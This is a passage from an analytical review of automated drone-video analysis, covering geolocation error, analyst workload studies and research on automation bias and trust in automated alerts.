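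A CE90 can also be wrong. The Air Force guide divides errors into random errors, systematic errors and blunders, and its basic error distribution assumes that only random errors remain. But removing a systematic error requires detecting it, for example by comparing a landmark's computed position with its surveyed one. If a camera mount is slightly bent, repeated measurements may agree closely but all be wrong in the same direction.

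### Errors measured in flight

Published field tests mostly involve small drones close to their targets. In *GLIDE*, a search-and-rescue system, drones guide a ground vehicle, and their cameras point straight down, which makes it easier to locate objects accurately. *GLIDE* (2025) reports that positions are typically accurate to about a metre in steady flight, and that satellite positioning is the largest source of error. Corrections from a fixed ground receiver, a technique called RTK, bring the error below a metre.

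Russell Bernal and colleagues tested two drones on a Michigan farm, over flat ground and a small gully. They directed a drone to aim its camera at a given point, then had the software compute the coordinates of the centre of the picture. The computed position differed from the given point by 1.5 metres on average and 4.2 metres at most.

These figures are a poor measure of the true error on the ground. The drone used its own estimate of its position both to aim the camera and to compute the coordinates, so a mistake in that estimate largely cancelled out. At one site 274 to 275 metres above sea level, a drone on the ground reported heights from about 270 to 280 metres. When the drone aimed its camera at a point on the ground, the camera pointed at a different place, but the software still returned roughly the coordinates the drone had been given.

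When the software located a person in the picture, the computed position was too close to the drone if the drone's height estimate was too low, and too far away if the estimate was too high. During tests at the gully when the navigation satellites were badly placed in the sky, the researchers saw errors of more than 10 metres. The drone also flew off course and nearly hit some trees. Anyone evaluating a geolocation system should therefore compare its output with independently surveyed positions.

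None of these results carries over directly to a Reaper. A pointing error of 1 milliradian shifts the estimated position by 10 centimetres at a range of 100 metres and by 5 metres at 5 kilometres. There seem to be no public figures for the accuracy of the coordinates that Maven produces from drone video.

### Using several views

A laser rangefinder measures the distance to the target, so the software no longer needs the terrain model to find where the line ends. In the example, this would reduce the effect of a 1-milliradian vertical pointing error from 10 metres along the ground to 2.5 metres. The sideways error would stay at 5 metres.

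Viewing a stationary object from several directions also helps. Lines of sight from two different places cross at the object, which gives its distance without a terrain model. If an aircraft does use a terrain model, it can reduce the error by circling the object and averaging the computed positions. For example, if the model is 10 metres too low, each computed position of a parked truck lies 17 metres beyond the truck as seen from the aircraft. Errors from opposite sides of the circle are in opposite directions, so they tend to cancel in the average. Averaging frames taken from only one side would not reduce the error, however many frames were used.

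The views have to be far enough apart. *Distant Object Localisation from Noisy Image Segmentation Sequences* (2025) describes two drone tests of this method. In one, the camera moved up to 250 metres while filming a telecom mast about 700 metres away, and in the other, up to 230 metres while filming industrial smoke 1,770 metres away. An error of 1 milliradian in the angle between the two lines of sight would change the estimated distance by about 2 metres for the mast and 14 metres for the smoke.

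The smoke was also drifting away from the top of the chimney, which the researchers used as its true position, so they expected an error of 50 to 200 metres before they ran the software. A moving vehicle causes a similar error, because lines of sight from different moments point to different places. Two aircraft with synchronised clocks would avoid this by filming the vehicle at the same time.

### When satellite navigation fails

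An older edition of *JP 3-09.3*, the American doctrine on close air support, warns that buildings and enemy jamming can degrade satellite navigation. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals. An aircraft can then estimate its position from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, but small errors accumulate and the estimate drifts. If it drifts by 100 metres, every coordinate computed from the video moves by about 100 metres too. Spoofing, in which an adversary transmits false satellite signals, can have the same effect with no obvious loss of signal. In both cases the distances between objects stay about right, so the map may look plausible until someone notices that trucks on a road have been plotted in the field beside it.

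One remedy is to match the video to a map. *PiLoT* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs no satellite or inertial data once it has a rough starting position. The system, developed partly at China's National University of Defense Technology, uses a three-dimensional map to draw what the camera should see from its estimated position, then adjusts the estimate until the drawing matches the real frame. To cope with sudden movements, it starts each frame from 144 slightly different estimates and keeps the best result. It ran at more than 25 frames a second on a computer small enough to carry on an aircraft.

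Cheng and colleagues tested it on eight real drone flights, with 7,200 frames in all, using a map two years older than the video.

| Method | Within 1 m | Within 3 m | Within 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiLoT | 90.8% | 94.3% | 96.9% |
| Matching each frame separately (Render2Loc) | 87.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Tracking between frames, with a map correction every second (Render2ORB) | 72.1% | 84.6% | 89.7% |

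This accuracy is impressive for a system without satellite navigation, but the researchers gave the software the target's exact pixel, so the figures exclude detector errors. The method also needs a detailed three-dimensional model of the area and may do worse in dense fog. The two-year gap brought changes in season and light, but a town flattened by shelling since the map was made would probably be much harder to match. Any error in the map also carries over to the coordinates.

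Image matching can be far less precise. *UAV Object Detection and Positioning in a Mining Industrial Metaverse* (2025) used 625 reference images of a mine to estimate a drone's position and direction in 125 images taken on a different day. The estimates were wrong by an average of 3.69 metres and 1.77 degrees. At 5 kilometres, the error in direction alone could shift a target's estimated location sideways by about 150 metres. The two errors may partly cancel, since the software looks for the combination of position and direction that best fits the image. Even so, a method that works at close range over a mine may be useless from far away.

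### What can go wrong when coordinates are automatic

Software that computes a coordinate for every detection can produce thousands before anyone has asked how reliable they are. The number of decimal places does not show how accurate a coordinate is. In one of Russell Bernal and colleagues' software tests, the program returned a latitude with 14 decimal places. The last place corresponds to about a billionth of a metre, but the system's field errors sometimes exceeded 10 metres. The researchers' procedure ends by showing the position on a map in a way that reflects its uncertainty. During testing, they found that even they sometimes lacked a clear idea of how uncertain the system was.

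The Air Force guide distinguishes precision from accuracy. An analyst might measure an object in an image to within 6 inches even though its position on the Earth is known only to within 100 feet. The guide recommends stating the accuracy along with the coordinates, which an automated system could do by drawing a circle or an ellipse instead of a dot. The shape would have to change size with the viewing angle and the quality of the satellite signal, because a fixed size based on the manufacturer's figure would be too small in bad conditions.

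Geolocation also can't correct a wrong label. If the detector mistakes a farmer's truck for a missile launcher, the software computes the truck's position just as accurately as it would the launcher's. A CE90 of 5 metres therefore does not mean there is a 90 per cent chance of a launcher within 5 metres of the reported position. If 60 per cent of alerts are correct, and position errors are equally common among correct and false alerts, the chance is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 per cent.

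An identity switch moves the point on the map to another object. In the earlier example, the two white cars under a bridge were one lane apart, so the point would jump by only 3.5 metres. With a CE90 of 23 metres, nobody could distinguish that jump from ordinary error.

Coordinates also go out of date. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 84 metres in a minute, and a truck at 54 kilometres an hour covers 900, so a position that was accurate when the camera took the frame may be useless by the time somebody reads it. *GLIDE*'s drones store their detections when they lose contact and send them once they reconnect. This is sensible for a search team, but it means that a new message may contain an old position. A display that shows only when the message arrived, and not when the camera took the frame, could mislead its user.

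People then copy coordinates into chat messages, spreadsheets and other systems, often without the time, the error estimate or the video frame. They may also leave out the datum, the reference system used to define the coordinates. The same latitude and longitude can refer to different places in different datums, and *JP 3-09.3* warns that mixing datums can cause significant errors.

Losing the source makes it harder to tell whether two reports agree. Two systems may show a truck at the same place because two sensors saw it, or because one system copied the other. If two independent positions each have a CE90 of 23 metres, the difference between them has a CE90 of roughly 32 metres. A 50-metre gap would suggest two trucks, while a 20-metre gap would be normal for one. An analyst with only the coordinates can't make this calculation, and may count one truck twice or treat two trucks as one.

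### What certified measurement adds

The American military has a separate procedure, called target coordinate mensuration, for measuring a position when its accuracy matters. *Application of Mensuration Technology to Improve the Accuracy of Field Artillery* (Day, 2013) quotes the official definition, which requires analysts to understand and report the errors in their source and measurement. Certification covers both the process and the person. Day, an Army major, writes that mensuration can be more accurate than satellite positioning.

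Analysts often work with pairs of reference images taken from different angles, which together show the ground in three dimensions. The mapping agency has already calculated the geometry of these images and supplies an accuracy figure with them. The analyst marks the place seen in the video on both images, and the program calculates its latitude, longitude and height. This largely removes the drone's navigation, camera and clock errors from the result. Because the analyst has to look at the place, they may also notice that the software's coordinate is on the wrong side of a wall.

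The method works best for fixed objects, such as buildings and bridges. A truck that arrived this morning will not be in last year's reference images, so the analyst has to measure the spot where it is standing, using a nearby wall or junction as a guide. If the truck moves, the measurement is still accurate for that spot but no longer gives the truck's location. Certified measurement does not establish who is in a house or whether the detector labelled the house correctly. Analysts can also mark the wrong one of two similar houses, and the accuracy figure supplied with the images does not cover that mistake.

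## Does automated detection reduce the analyst's workload?

Automated detection can make video easier to search, but there is little evidence that it reduces an analyst's overall workload. The published experiments are small, and most used students, simulated drones or software that did not detect objects. In two of the more detailed experiments, people found more targets with the software, but their measured workload stayed about the same.

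### What makes watching video tiring

An analyst looking for a truck in recorded video can narrow the search by place or time, but must then watch everything that is left. *Cognitive Load Assessment for Intelligence Analysts through FMV (FMV) Analytics* (Wilson and Patel, 2015) reports that this took so long that most recorded video went unwatched.

Live video is tiring in a different way. Important events are rare and come without warning, so the analyst has to keep watching a street closely even when nothing is happening. *Applications of Machine Learning in Assessing Cognitive Load* (2025), a review of research on drone operators, cites evidence that both monotony and intense work cause substantial fatigue, even on short shifts. People can perform badly when they have too little to do, so reducing the work on a quiet shift does not always help.

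Analysts also have to report what they see. They exchange chat messages with the aircraft's crew, answer questions from the unit on the ground and warn of civilians nearby. In a full crew, a second analyst handles much of this, but the crews that RAND described were often short-handed. An object detector does none of this work, and each detection an analyst confirms may add to what they have to report.

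### How researchers measure workload

NASA-TLX is a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. In the full version, they also compare the six scales two at a time and choose the one that mattered more. There are 15 pairs, and the number of times someone chooses a scale becomes its weight:

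overall workload = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15

On the performance scale, a high score means the task went badly. The total can therefore fall because people are pleased with their results, even if the task was just as demanding.

A second task gives a more direct sign of how much attention someone has to spare. For example, the person may have to respond to tones while watching the video, and slow or missed responses suggest that the video is taking up most of their attention. However, the second task adds work of its own.

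Researchers also record bodily signals. An EEG measures the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, and a program estimates workload from it. Eye trackers record blinks, pupil size, fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) and saccades (the jumps between them). People tend to blink less and have wider pupils when they are working harder, but pupils also respond to the brightness of the screen.

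Measures of workload often disagree. *Investigation of the sensitivity of physiological, performance, and subjective measures* (Tripp, Nelson and colleagues, 2014) compared several of them for the Air Force Research Laboratory. Twenty students and graduates of an intelligence training school watched one-minute clips of real aerial video and counted things such as people entering a building. Five experienced analysts had already rated how hard each counting task was.

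Participants counted much less accurately on the harder clips and reported a higher workload on the NASA-TLX. The durations of their fixations and saccades also differed, but their heart rate did not change significantly. The eye-tracking results are tentative because the researchers did not correct for testing several measures.

Results differed even among the six NASA-TLX scales. Participants rated mental demand and effort higher on the harder clips but did not rate their own performance significantly worse, which suggests that they didn't realise how inaccurate their counts were. An analyst's impression is therefore weak evidence that a tool is helping.

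The findings also disagree because people respond differently to a harder task. Some try harder, which raises their workload but protects their results, while others stop trying to catch everything, so their workload stays level and their results get worse. A workload score means little unless researchers also report how well people did the task.

### The Army's study at Fort Huachuca

The closest thing to a test on working analysts took place in June 2014 at Fort Huachuca, an Army base in Arizona. The Army tested whether Advanced Video Activity Analytics, the video system described earlier, made analysts more effective and reduced their workload. The participants were experienced soldiers.

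Each analyst worked through four scenarios, with ten minutes for each. They read a short account of the situation, then searched stored video for one main target and marked any other listed objects of military interest. In two scenarios, they could use a filter that removed poor-quality video, based on its V-NIIRS rating. The researchers varied which scenarios came with the filter so that an easy scenario would not favour one condition.

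| Average per scenario | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Videos returned by a search | 14.07 | 6.27 |
| Videos watched | 5.36 | 3.73 |
| Main targets found | 57% | 80% |
| Time to find a main target | 2.55 minutes | 5.97 minutes |
| Objects marked | 5.57 | 6.47 |
| EEG workload, from 0 to 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Wilson and Patel give click counts for eight analysts and EEG results for six, and warn that these are too few people for standard statistical tests. Their averages and spreads are consistent with analysts finding 8 main targets in 14 searches without the filter and 12 in 15 with it. If the filter made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in four.

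The longer search times are also hard to interpret. Wilson and Patel suggest that analysts without the filter found only the more obvious targets, which brought down their average time. That probably explains part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it. If the analysts with the filter had found eight obvious targets just as quickly, their other four would have taken nearly 13 minutes each, which is over the 10-minute limit. They were probably slower on some of the easier targets too, unless the difference was partly chance.

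The EEG figure is the average probability that an analyst's workload was high. None of the six analysts' averages changed by more than 0.02 when they used the filter. An analyst who found the main target early could spend the remaining minutes looking for others, so the filter may have reduced the effort needed to find each target without reducing how hard analysts worked from minute to minute.

The other measures were largely inconclusive. With the filter, analysts blinked slightly less and made slightly more fixations, but these differences were not statistically significant. Their responses to tones were about as fast and accurate in both conditions, except that one analyst missed several tones in a scenario with the filter. The researchers also collected NASA-TLX ratings, but Wilson and Patel give no scores.

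About 98 per cent of clicks were to play, pause or move through the video, and five of the eight analysts clicked more than 7,000 times over the four scenarios. An object detector that took the analyst straight to a truck's first appearance could remove much of that work.

The filter sorted whole videos by picture quality and drew no boxes around objects, so analysts had no false detections to reject. The results are therefore very limited evidence about the workload of using a detector. Wilson and Patel wrote that the next tests would concentrate on object detection, but there seem to be no published results from those tests.

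### Trials with detection software

A small German experiment addressed the question more directly. In *Pilot study on real-time motion detection in UAS video data*, Hild, Krüger and colleagues (2017) asked ten people to find moving targets in drone video both with and without motion-detection software. They also compared selecting targets by mouse and by gaze.

Combining motion detection with gaze input increased correct selections ("up to 62%") and lowered NASA-TLX workload. The figure could be either the increase or the final success rate, and "up to" suggests that it was the best of several results. Some of the benefit may have come from the gaze input. Participants had only one task, which was the one the software performed, whereas an analyst also has to decide whether a moving car matters and report it.

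The largest reported gains come from Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance charity. Its *AI and Non-Technical Survey* describes using AI to analyse drone imagery in Ukraine, where survey teams look for evidence of mines before clearance begins. In a six-week trial in 2025, the team with AI identified more than twice as much hazardous land per person-hour as the team without it, but the AI did not significantly shorten the time needed to finish a survey.

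The charity also reports up to 2.85 times greater accuracy. It measured accuracy as the share of each assigned area that a team confirmed as hazardous, which would also be higher if the team happened to have more heavily mined land. The charity did not assign teams and sites at random, and it does not claim that the AI caused the difference.

Over a year of operations, surveys with AI covered 13.4 per cent of sites but accounted for 76.4 per cent of the hazardous land identified, about 21 times as much per site as surveys without AI. This gap is much larger than the one in the trial, probably because staff used AI mainly where they already expected to find mines.

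The trial mainly measured accuracy and output per person-hour, neither of which measures workload. Someone who finds twice as much in an hour may be more or less tired at the end of it. Mines also don't move, so surveyors can study an image for longer than an analyst can spend on a moving car.

### Choosing what needs attention first

Software can also help by showing people what to look at next. Lim, Choi and Yang (2019) tested this in *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment* with 30 volunteers, each in charge of six simulated drones. The drones flew themselves, and whenever one reached a marked zone, the volunteer had a few seconds to decide whether the drone's picture contained a target. Each ten-minute session included 170 of these decisions.

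The targets were text boxes on photographs, and volunteers had to find them without help. The adaptive control station turned a drone's panel red when time was short and recommended which drone to deal with first. It based the recommendation on the time left, the volunteer's usual speed and where they were looking.

| Measure | Ordinary station | Adaptive station |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 3.20 s | 2.93 s |
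| Decisions completed | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Correct decisions | 88.4% | 90.4% |
| Pupil diameter | 4.32 mm | 4.18 mm |
| Time spent blinking | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| Estimated number of drones one person can handle | 3.01 | 3.26 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in blinking. Lim and colleagues took the smaller pupils as a sign of lower workload, but the adaptive station also changed the screen colours, which could also have affected pupil size. The drop in blinking, if it was real, suggested higher workload. The improvements in speed and accuracy are easier to trust, though they were small.

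### When the automation fails

*The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators' Performance* (2025) describes an experiment in which people had to take over from software. Twenty students in Beijing used a joystick to keep a crosshair on a target while software handled three other jobs: responding to warning lights and gauges, tuning radios, and keeping fuel tanks at the right level. They completed ten six-minute scenarios. In nine, the software stopped doing one, two or all three jobs for one, two or three separate minutes.

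The researchers analysed results from 19 students. NASA-TLX workload rose with the number of jobs that failed and with the number of failures, and the students' control of the crosshair got worse. But when the students had to take over only the lights and gauges, their workload was not significantly higher than with no failure. The researchers also paused each scenario to ask the students what was going on, and found no significant change in how well they answered.

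The researchers concluded that failures raised workload by reducing trust in the automation. This is plausible, since people who distrust software may keep checking it. But the students rated trust and workload at the end of the same scenario, so the extra work may have lowered their trust instead.

Object detectors' failures are often less visible than those in Beijing, which left work that somebody had to do. When a detector misses a truck, the results get worse but the analyst's workload stays the same. False alarms do create work, so a team that adjusts a detector only to reduce its analysts' workload will tend to raise the confidence threshold and miss more targets.

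### From searching to checking

A detector does part of the searching, but the analyst then has to check what it finds. For each alert, the analyst looks at the box drawn on the video, may rewind or zoom in, decides whether the label is right, and returns to what they were doing. Whether this is less work than searching depends mainly on how many alerts there are and how long each takes to check.

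In an earlier example, 2,000 vehicles passed a camera and a detector produced about 42 alerts, of which about 40 were false. If the vehicles passed in an hour and each alert took 30 seconds to check, the analyst would spend 21 minutes on alerts. This would save a lot of time if the analyst could ignore the video between alerts. But if the analyst still had to watch the whole feed in case the software missed something, checking alerts would add 21 minutes of work. It would also interrupt the watching, so the analyst could miss a target that the software had not flagged.

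*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, October 2026) describes the same change as a move "from plotting to checking". In this system, an operator types one sentence, such as a request to check whether any house is on fire. A language model chooses which places on a map to inspect, and software divides them among up to five drones. A small vision-language model then examines the drones' pictures and reports any that seem to show the incident.

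In 255 simulated missions, the system located the incident 244 times (95.7 per cent). It also reported 37 pictures in a typical mission for somebody to check. The share of those pictures that showed the incident varied with the kind of incident.

| Incident | Typical share of correct pictures | False pictures among 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Wildfire | 57% | 16 |
| Building fire | 68% | 12 |
| Vehicle collision | 74% | 10 |
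| Oil spill | 95% | 2 |

At ten seconds each, checking 37 pictures would take about six minutes, nearly as long as three drones needed to fly the mission. Much of that work is repetitive because the drones took a picture every 16 metres and each picture covered about 170 metres of ground. An object directly below the route could therefore appear in ten pictures in a row, and sixteen pictures with false detections might come from only two or three objects. Sautenkov and colleagues suggest grouping neighbouring pictures into one report and putting the highest-scoring reports first.

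Checking would not have prevented most of the 11 mission failures. In five, the system planned no route near the incident. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but the software reported no picture of it. An operator might have spotted a gap in the planned route, which the system displays before take-off. But no operators took part in the study, so it provides no evidence about how much work checking would take or how many errors people would catch.

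Software can also make the job harder by delaying the video. *A Scalable Architecture for Operational FMV Exploitation* (Thissell et al., 2015) describes the Army system tested at Fort Huachuca and states that controlling a camera becomes tiring and frustrating when the delay exceeds 200 milliseconds. In the paper's tests, a module that steadied the picture added 682 milliseconds with small frames and 1,400 with larger ones. A newer computer would reduce this delay, but the module also waited for ten frames before producing anything, which takes a third of a second at 30 frames a second. One way to avoid the problem is to show the operator the live picture immediately and add the detection boxes when they are ready.

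### Two thresholds instead of one

Software with a single confidence threshold treats a doubtful detection the same way as a near-certain one. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes a search-and-rescue simulator that uses two thresholds. Its detector made too many mistakes to work unsupervised, so an operator has to approve every suspected target.

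If a detection scores above the higher threshold, the drone stops, sends an alert and waits for the operator. If it scores only above the lower one, the drone takes a closer look by itself while sending the operator a less urgent alert, which expires if they are too busy to answer. If the closer look raises the score above the higher threshold, the alert becomes urgent. Otherwise the drone dismisses it and moves on.

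The earlier invented case of 50 trucks shows how this could help. With thresholds of 0.7 and 0.4, the 40 stronger detections would go straight to the operator, and the drone would take a closer look at the other 35, of which 9 were real trucks. Suppose the closer look raised the scores of 7 real trucks and 3 false detections.

| Threshold | Alerts that need an answer | Correct | False | Precision | Recall |
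|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 only | 40 | 36 | 4 | 90% | 72% |
| 0.4 only | 75 | 45 | 30 | 60% | 90% |
| Both, with a closer look | 50 | 43 | 7 | 86% | 86% |

The operator would have 25 fewer alerts to answer than with the lower threshold alone, but two more trucks would be missed. The closer look helps only if it provides new information. A rock that resembles a person from one side may not from another, but the detector might mistake a good decoy for a target both times. Each closer look also takes flying time. In FMV, zooming in on a doubtful object could mean losing sight of the car the analyst was following.

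Barr and colleagues tested a program that advised the operator what to do next, rather than comparing two thresholds with one. They recruited 40 people in two batches, and those in the second batch ran six simulated drones with and without the advice. With it, they found 20 per cent more targets and covered 26 per cent more ground.

Participants' overall NASA-TLX scores were almost the same with the advice (57.52) as without it (58.94). With the advice, they thought they had performed better and rated mental demand slightly lower, but they rated physical demand higher. They also changed search settings more often, averaging 6.75 times per scenario with the advice and 2.25 times without it.

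The researchers used recordings of eight operators to simulate the effect of each raising both thresholds, lowering both or leaving them alone. Raising them found the most targets for five operators, and leaving them alone was best for the other three. Lowering them was never best, which suggests that the operators, not the detector, limited how many targets were found, because more alerts only lengthened the queue. However, the simulation assumed that each operator's speed and accuracy would stay the same, and people with fewer alerts might take more care over each.

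How alerts were displayed also affected the operators' work. In an early version, drone alerts and advice appeared under separate tabs. Operators felt pressured to answer the alerts and often missed important advice, so the researchers combined both in one colour-coded list.

### More feeds for each analyst

Even when software saves time, it may not reduce the analyst's workload. The Army's goals for its video system included reducing the burden on analysts and increasing the amount of video they watched. These goals compete, since an analyst who saves an hour can either rest or watch another hour of video. Analysts are more likely to watch more video because so much of what is recorded goes unwatched. Project Maven's leaders also wanted more work from each analyst.

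In the example with 42 alerts an hour, checking one feed took 21 minutes. Two feeds would take 42 minutes and three would take 63, which is more than the hour available. Alerts also tend to come in bursts, so queues would form well before the average reached 60 minutes. The organisation would search three times as much video with one analyst, which may well be worthwhile, but the analyst would have less spare time than before.

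Lin (2017), in a dissertation on Air Force drone operators, noted that automation might let one person manage several drones at once. In Barr and colleagues' experiment, participants thought they could manage 7.54 drones with the advice and 6.83 without it. Both figures are guesses, because nobody in the experiment had managed more than six. If a commander assigned a seventh drone based on these figures, the extra work could use up whatever capacity the advice had freed.

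## How do automated alerts change what people notice and decide?

When a detector raises an alert, an analyst watching aerial video may act as if there is a target, for example by accepting a box's label and reporting a target. When the detector is silent, the analyst may act as if there is nothing to find, for example by answering chat messages because there is no box on the screen. Psychologists call the first response compliance and the second reliance. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler use these terms for alarms of every kind.

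Ideally, compliance would depend on how many alerts are correct, and reliance on how many targets the software misses. In the earlier example with 2,000 vehicles, only about 4 per cent of the alerts were correct, so the analyst should doubt each one. It is harder to judge how far to trust the absence of an alert. Software that never raised an alert would be right about 1,998 of the 2,000 vehicles, so it can seem reliable even though it misses every target.

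### False alarms and misses

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students at the University of Illinois used a joystick to keep a drifting ball in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge. They pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 30-second trials. One group had no help, and the other three heard a spoken alert. The researchers told these three groups whether the alerts were perfectly reliable and, if not, which kind of mistake to expect.

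| Aid | Correct alerts | False alarms | Misses | Time to report a failure | Time after a correct alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

False alarms reduced compliance. Students who heard them took four times as long to respond to a correct alert as students with the perfect aid, presumably because they checked the gauge first. They still accepted 35 per cent of the false alarms.

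Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alerts at once, since these were never wrong, but they stopped assuming that no alert meant no failure. They watched the gauge themselves and caught 95 per cent of the failures that the aid missed. Their joystick control was worse, with an average tracking error of 182, compared with 131 or less for students with no aid or a perfect one.

False alarms also seem to have reduced reliance. The aid that gave them never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until they heard an alert. But their tracking error, measured before any alert had sounded, was 243. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more readily than misses and may come to distrust the aid altogether. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an earlier eye-tracking study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues,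 found that frequent false alarms drew pilots' attention to the gauges and away from their other tasks.

A gauge is much simpler than video, and the students had at least 18 seconds to catch a failure that the aid had missed, whereas a truck may cross a gap between buildings in three seconds. The screen also flashed green or red after each trial to show whether the student had been right. Analysts will notice false alarms as soon as they check them, but they rarely get feedback about misses, so they may keep relying on software that misses a great deal.

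### Marked and unmarked targets

An alert directs attention to one object and may draw it away from others. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull tested this in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (1998). Eight military and eight civilian participants searched for tanks, soldiers and land mines in hilly terrain projected on three walls of a room. A simulated helmet display showed an arrow pointing towards every tank and half the mines, but never towards a soldier.

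In a tenth of the trials, a nuclear device also appeared near a tank or a soldier. The researchers had told participants that reporting the device took priority, and they gave it more contrast than the other targets. The display never marked it. Participants found the device 72 per cent of the time when it was near an unmarked soldier, but only 53 per cent of the time when it was near a marked tank.

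The arrows helped participants find marked mines much faster than unmarked ones, and the benefit was about the same for military and civilian participants. But each trial ended once a participant had reported one object, so when an arrow led them quickly to the tank, they had less time to notice the device. Analysts can keep looking after dealing with an alert, so they might miss less in practice. They could also miss more if they zoom in on the marked object and everything else leaves the frame.

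In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Yeh and Wickens ran a similar test with 16 military personnel, who flew a simulated drone over camouflaged targets. The cues were either always correct or correct 75 per cent of the time, and they again drew attention away from unexpected targets.

Current detectors could make this problem worse because they find vehicles more reliably than people, as the earlier test results showed. A likely result is that the detector draws a box around a truck but not around the child beside it.

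### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) looked for it in a simulated drone strike in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, with 135 undergraduates in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. Participants saw eight aerial pictures, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried and how sure they were, and a robot agreed or disagreed at random. They could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

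| | Undergraduates | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Accuracy before the advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants changed their answer 67.9 per cent of the time when a humanoid robot disagreed with them and 65.1 per cent of the time when a plain machine disagreed in a text box. In both groups, people were less willing to change "civilians" to "enemies" than "enemies" to "civilians".

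Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and argue that one might have expected people to disregard a robot that disagreed with them half the time. I'm less sure participants should have seen that as a warning. Two people who are each right 72 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, disagree in about 40 per cent of cases. That is roughly five trials out of 12, and the robot disagreed in six. Nobody told participants whether their answers were correct, and most were unsure of their memory, so deferring to a partner that seemed competent was fairly reasonable. Analysts could be in the same position if they never learn which alerts were right. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not model real targeting, since it tested memory for a symbol and participants had nothing in the picture to inspect.

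*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to the analyst's. Seventeen volunteers with an average age of 24 wore virtual-reality headsets that showed the view from a drone flying 25 metres above the ground. As each object came into view, a marker appeared over it, red if the software classed it as a target and blue if not. The volunteers had 2.5 seconds to give their own answer on whether it was a target. The researchers had warned them that the software made mistakes.

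In dim light, the volunteers were right 43.5 per cent of the time when the marker was wrong, which is worse than guessing, and about 84 per cent of the time over all trials. Their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Even when very confident, they were right in only about 58 per cent of the trials with a wrong marker. The researchers call the wrong markers "deception", but a detector that made mistakes would have put the same colours on the screen. They report no trials without advice, so it is hard to tell how much of the error came from the marker and how much from the dim light.

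*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, May 2026) compared instant advice that was right 78 per cent of the time with advice that was right 90 per cent of the time but arrived about a second later.

| Advice | Accuracy when it was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instant, 78% reliable | 87.1% | 50.2% |
| Delayed, 90% reliable | 90.3% | 61.1% |

The researchers attribute the difference to timing, because a delay lets people form their own view before they see the marker. This is plausible, but speed and reliability changed together, so either could be responsible. Some volunteers may also have answered before the delayed marker changed colour. The participants are described exactly as in the 2025 paper, so they are probably the same 17 people. The paper also describes the lighting as dim throughout in one place and as alternating between blocks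 in another. I would treat its result as a reason to run a better experiment.

The largest study is a survey experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, in which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify partly or wholly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile within 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds, participants then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct.

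Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice. This figure includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant, so it is not directly comparable with Holbrook and colleagues' much higher figures. If the advice disagreed half the time and participants changed their answers only then, they did so in about 46 per cent of disagreements.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored participants on their knowledge, experience and familiarity with AI. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the lowest scores, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the highest. They interpret this as aversion among beginners, overconfidence among people who know a little and better judgement among those who know more. The pattern fits that account, but changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong,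 and the overall rate of switching does not show whether people with high scores resisted bad advice more than good advice.

### Rejecting good advice

People also turn down correct advice. In Baker and colleagues' 2026 experiment, volunteers failed to give the right answer in 13 per cent of trials with correct instant advice and 10 per cent of trials with correct delayed advice, though some of these failures may have been missed deadlines rather than rejected advice. Combining the accuracy figures with the reliability of the advice gives an overall accuracy of about 79 per cent with instant advice and 87 per cent with delayed advice. The volunteers were therefore barely more accurate than the instant software, which would have scored 78 per cent alone, and slightly less accurate than the delayed software, which would have scored 90 per cent.

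People can distrust automated advice more when it concerns right and wrong. *Robots in the moral loop* describes a military field study in which participants considered ethical dilemmas with advice from a robot or a person. Those advised by the robot often doubted its moral understanding, even when it agreed with them, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." This distrust may not extend to a box labelled "truck", which looks like a statement of fact.

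### How far volunteers stand in for analysts

Horowitz and Kahn defend the use of ordinary adults because matching an aircraft to a short list of features takes little expertise. This is fair for their task, but their participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have given 2.5, so they had good reason to take advice.

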